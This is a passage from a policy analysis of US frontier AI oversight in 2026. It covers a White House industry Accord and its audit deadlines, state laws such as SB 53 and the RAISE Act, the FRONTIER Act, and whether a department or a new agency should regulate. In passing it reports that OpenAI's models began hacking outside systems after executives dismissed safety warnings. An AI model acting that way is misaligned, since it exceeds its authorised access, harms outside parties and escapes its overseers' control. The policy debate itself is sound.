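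Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while White House adviser David Sacks treated the companies as having accepted responsibility for safety.

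The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the White House task force on AI. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

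These deadlines are short and give journalists and legislators something definite to check. However, Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date was set for the auditors to finish. "Auditor" could also mean someone who spends two weeks testing a finished model or someone with continuous access to training records and internal alerts. Only the second would have had a good chance of noticing what OpenAI's agents were doing in June. The companies will choose and pay their auditors, and nobody has promised to publish the findings.

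The table compares these instruments with the main bill in the House.

| Instrument | Who is responsible for oversight | Time to report an incident | Power over a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | 15 days; 24 hours in an emergency | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation, through a court |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | 72 hours | Penalties of up to $3 million, through a court |
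| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Can require repair or withdrawal, and fine |
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA, with other departments | None | None |
| White House Accord | The companies themselves | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce Department, under revisions proposed in November | Would require reports of serious incidents | Could order corrections under those revisions |

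### What a broken pledge could cost

No one can sue a company simply for breaking the Accord. If a company missed the December deadline and openly admitted it, the company would probably not have broken any law.

The legal risk begins when a company misleads people about what it is doing. If a developer tells customers that an independent auditor has approved its controls, but the auditor never had access to the models, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive, as it did with Eli Lilly's broken promise. The claim is more likely to count as material to a bank buying an AI agent than to a student using a free chatbot. A pledge that a company "will aim to" do something is harder to enforce than a statement of fact. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the December 3 meeting as a vice chair of the task force, so any case about a broken pledge would be partly about a promise he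 helped obtain.

State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws. California's attorney general can also use SB 53, which forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their own frameworks. If a developer copies its Accord commitments into its framework and then ignores them, the attorney general can seek penalties.

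Investors could also sue a listed company, or one selling shares to the public, if it misled them about its safety controls. Such suits will not help much if the company is candid about the risks. According to Basu, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked prospectus. An investor who had read that could not easily claim to have been misled about the danger.

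The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), already advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. That is sound advice for a company, but it shows the drawback of relying on deception law, which is that companies will make vaguer pledges as courts become more likely to enforce them.

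### The bills in Congress

The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, was released on June 4, 2026. It would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it.

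Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, then introduced the part about frontier developers separately on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). His five original cosponsors included Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The sponsors' summary lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, with requirements that vary by developer size (as described in Ripon Advance (2026), *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

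The bill appeared less than two weeks after the July attack, and members soon wanted to add to it. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought new language on containing models and a committee vote in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). In November Trahan proposed revisions that would go much further than another reporting duty by creating a Commerce Department office with the power to order corrections.

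Other proposals would give responsibility to different offices. On June 25 the House science committee approved an Obernolte bill to write CAISI, Commerce's model-testing office, into law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The office was created by executive action, and the administration has since given it another new name, which includes "Super Intelligence". A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal would put a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department, which has experience with classified work, and fine companies at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without taking part. The SAFE AI Act was still an outline in late 2026.

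None of these proposals had become law by December 5, 2026. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by September 17, but none had reached the floor. On September 16, Trahan and the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer urged House leaders to act immediately (Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

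Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse. The next Congress may be more willing to regulate. Democrats won at least 256 House seats and 55 in the Senate in November, and WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda. But most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and Trump can veto them, so a frontier AI law will still need Republican support.

### Existing agencies, one department or a new agency

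The administration prefers to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, as the vice president said when it presented the Accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). There is a serious case for this approach, because the companies employ most of the people who understand the newest models and can change a safeguard in days. They agreed to the Accord and set its first deadlines within about nine weeks, while the FRONTIER Act went more than four months without becoming law. The signatories can update their standards at regular meetings, but a statute might keep a computing threshold long after it stopped identifying the dangerous models. Existing law still punishes fraud, and sector regulators still control what AI does in hospitals and aircraft.

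The argument assumes that a company's leaders will act on bad news from their own staff. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor and a board committee may make such warnings harder to dismiss, but both would report to the same company. The Accord also does not cover developers that did not sign it, including Microsoft and Amazon.

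Supporters of a mandate for one existing department want warnings to reach someone outside the AI company. Commerce is the obvious candidate because its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests frontier models, and its export-control bureau has investigators and experience imposing penalties. Congress would have to add duties, money and the power to order corrections, but it would not have to create a new agency. Sector regulators could keep overseeing products in their sectors while Commerce oversaw training, testing and internal use.

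The Commerce Department has conflicting roles: it promotes American industry and decides which AI chips companies may sell abroad. WilmerHale notes that Democrats have already begun investigating the department's approval of chip sales to China, and expects questions about whether CAISI has kept its capacity and independence through recent changes of leadership and staff. Congress faced a similar conflict with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave safety regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

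Supporters of a new agency argue that, with only one job, it would have no exports to protect, and its leaders could not claim that loss of control over AI was another department's responsibility. Congress could let the agency pay specialists more than ordinary civil servants earn, fund it through fees on developers, and give its inspectors the right to enter laboratories, which the researchers who investigated OpenAI by invitation did not have. The agency could also look across sectors and act on what it found, whereas the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) can usually only make recommendations.

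A new agency would face its own risk of capture, or coming to serve the companies it regulates. It would oversee perhaps half a dozen companies, and many of its experts would come from those companies and later return to them. A department with broader duties depends less on one industry's goodwill. A new agency would also take time to build, though perhaps less than critics assume. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later, partly with staff transferred from other regulators. Its main mortgage rules did not take effect until 2014.

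Overlap depends more on how carefully Congress divides authority between regulators than on which body it chooses. If a model fails in a medical device, either a new AI agency or a Commerce office would need to know whether the FDA was in charge. Congress could require each regulator to pass on reports of faults in the underlying model, which would help in the case of the nurse's loan application whichever body received them.

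The department is faster, but the agency is more independent. Congress could make the department's office more independent by giving it protected funding, a director with a fixed term and a duty to publish its findings. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, have asked for something broader than the present arrangement. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they urge the task force's chairman to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats.

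### State laws while Congress decides

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, has divided Congress more than the safety duties have. Developers make a strong argument for it. They train one model for the whole country and cannot sensibly build a different one for each state. If California's rules become the national standard by default, people elsewhere have no vote on them. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

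Opponents answer that the states have the only binding American laws on frontier developers. Congress could override those laws and then fail to give a federal replacement enough money or power, much as it did with swaps in 2000. The Great American AI Act draft would at least have paired its three-year freeze on state laws with federal audits, but opponents had reason to ask whether the audits would be working before the state laws stopped applying.

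The Trump administration has moved against state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that keep those laws. The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

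A president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order, so the federal government needs a constitutional argument or a conflicting federal law to block one. In 2023 the Supreme Court weakened the argument that a state may not burden business elsewhere when it upheld California's rules on how farmers in other states raise pigs for pork sold in California. A free-speech challenge to SB 53's reporting requirements could be stronger, because in 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of another California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content.

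The order also asked the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones. The FCC would need authority over AI models, which the Communications Act does not mention. Without that authority, it would probably fail, as it did when it tried to override state net neutrality rules.

SB 53 offers a less confrontational way to reduce duplicate reporting. It lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a report made under a federal rule in place of a state one, if the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer could then meet both requirements with a single incident report to the federal government, but no such federal rule exists yet.
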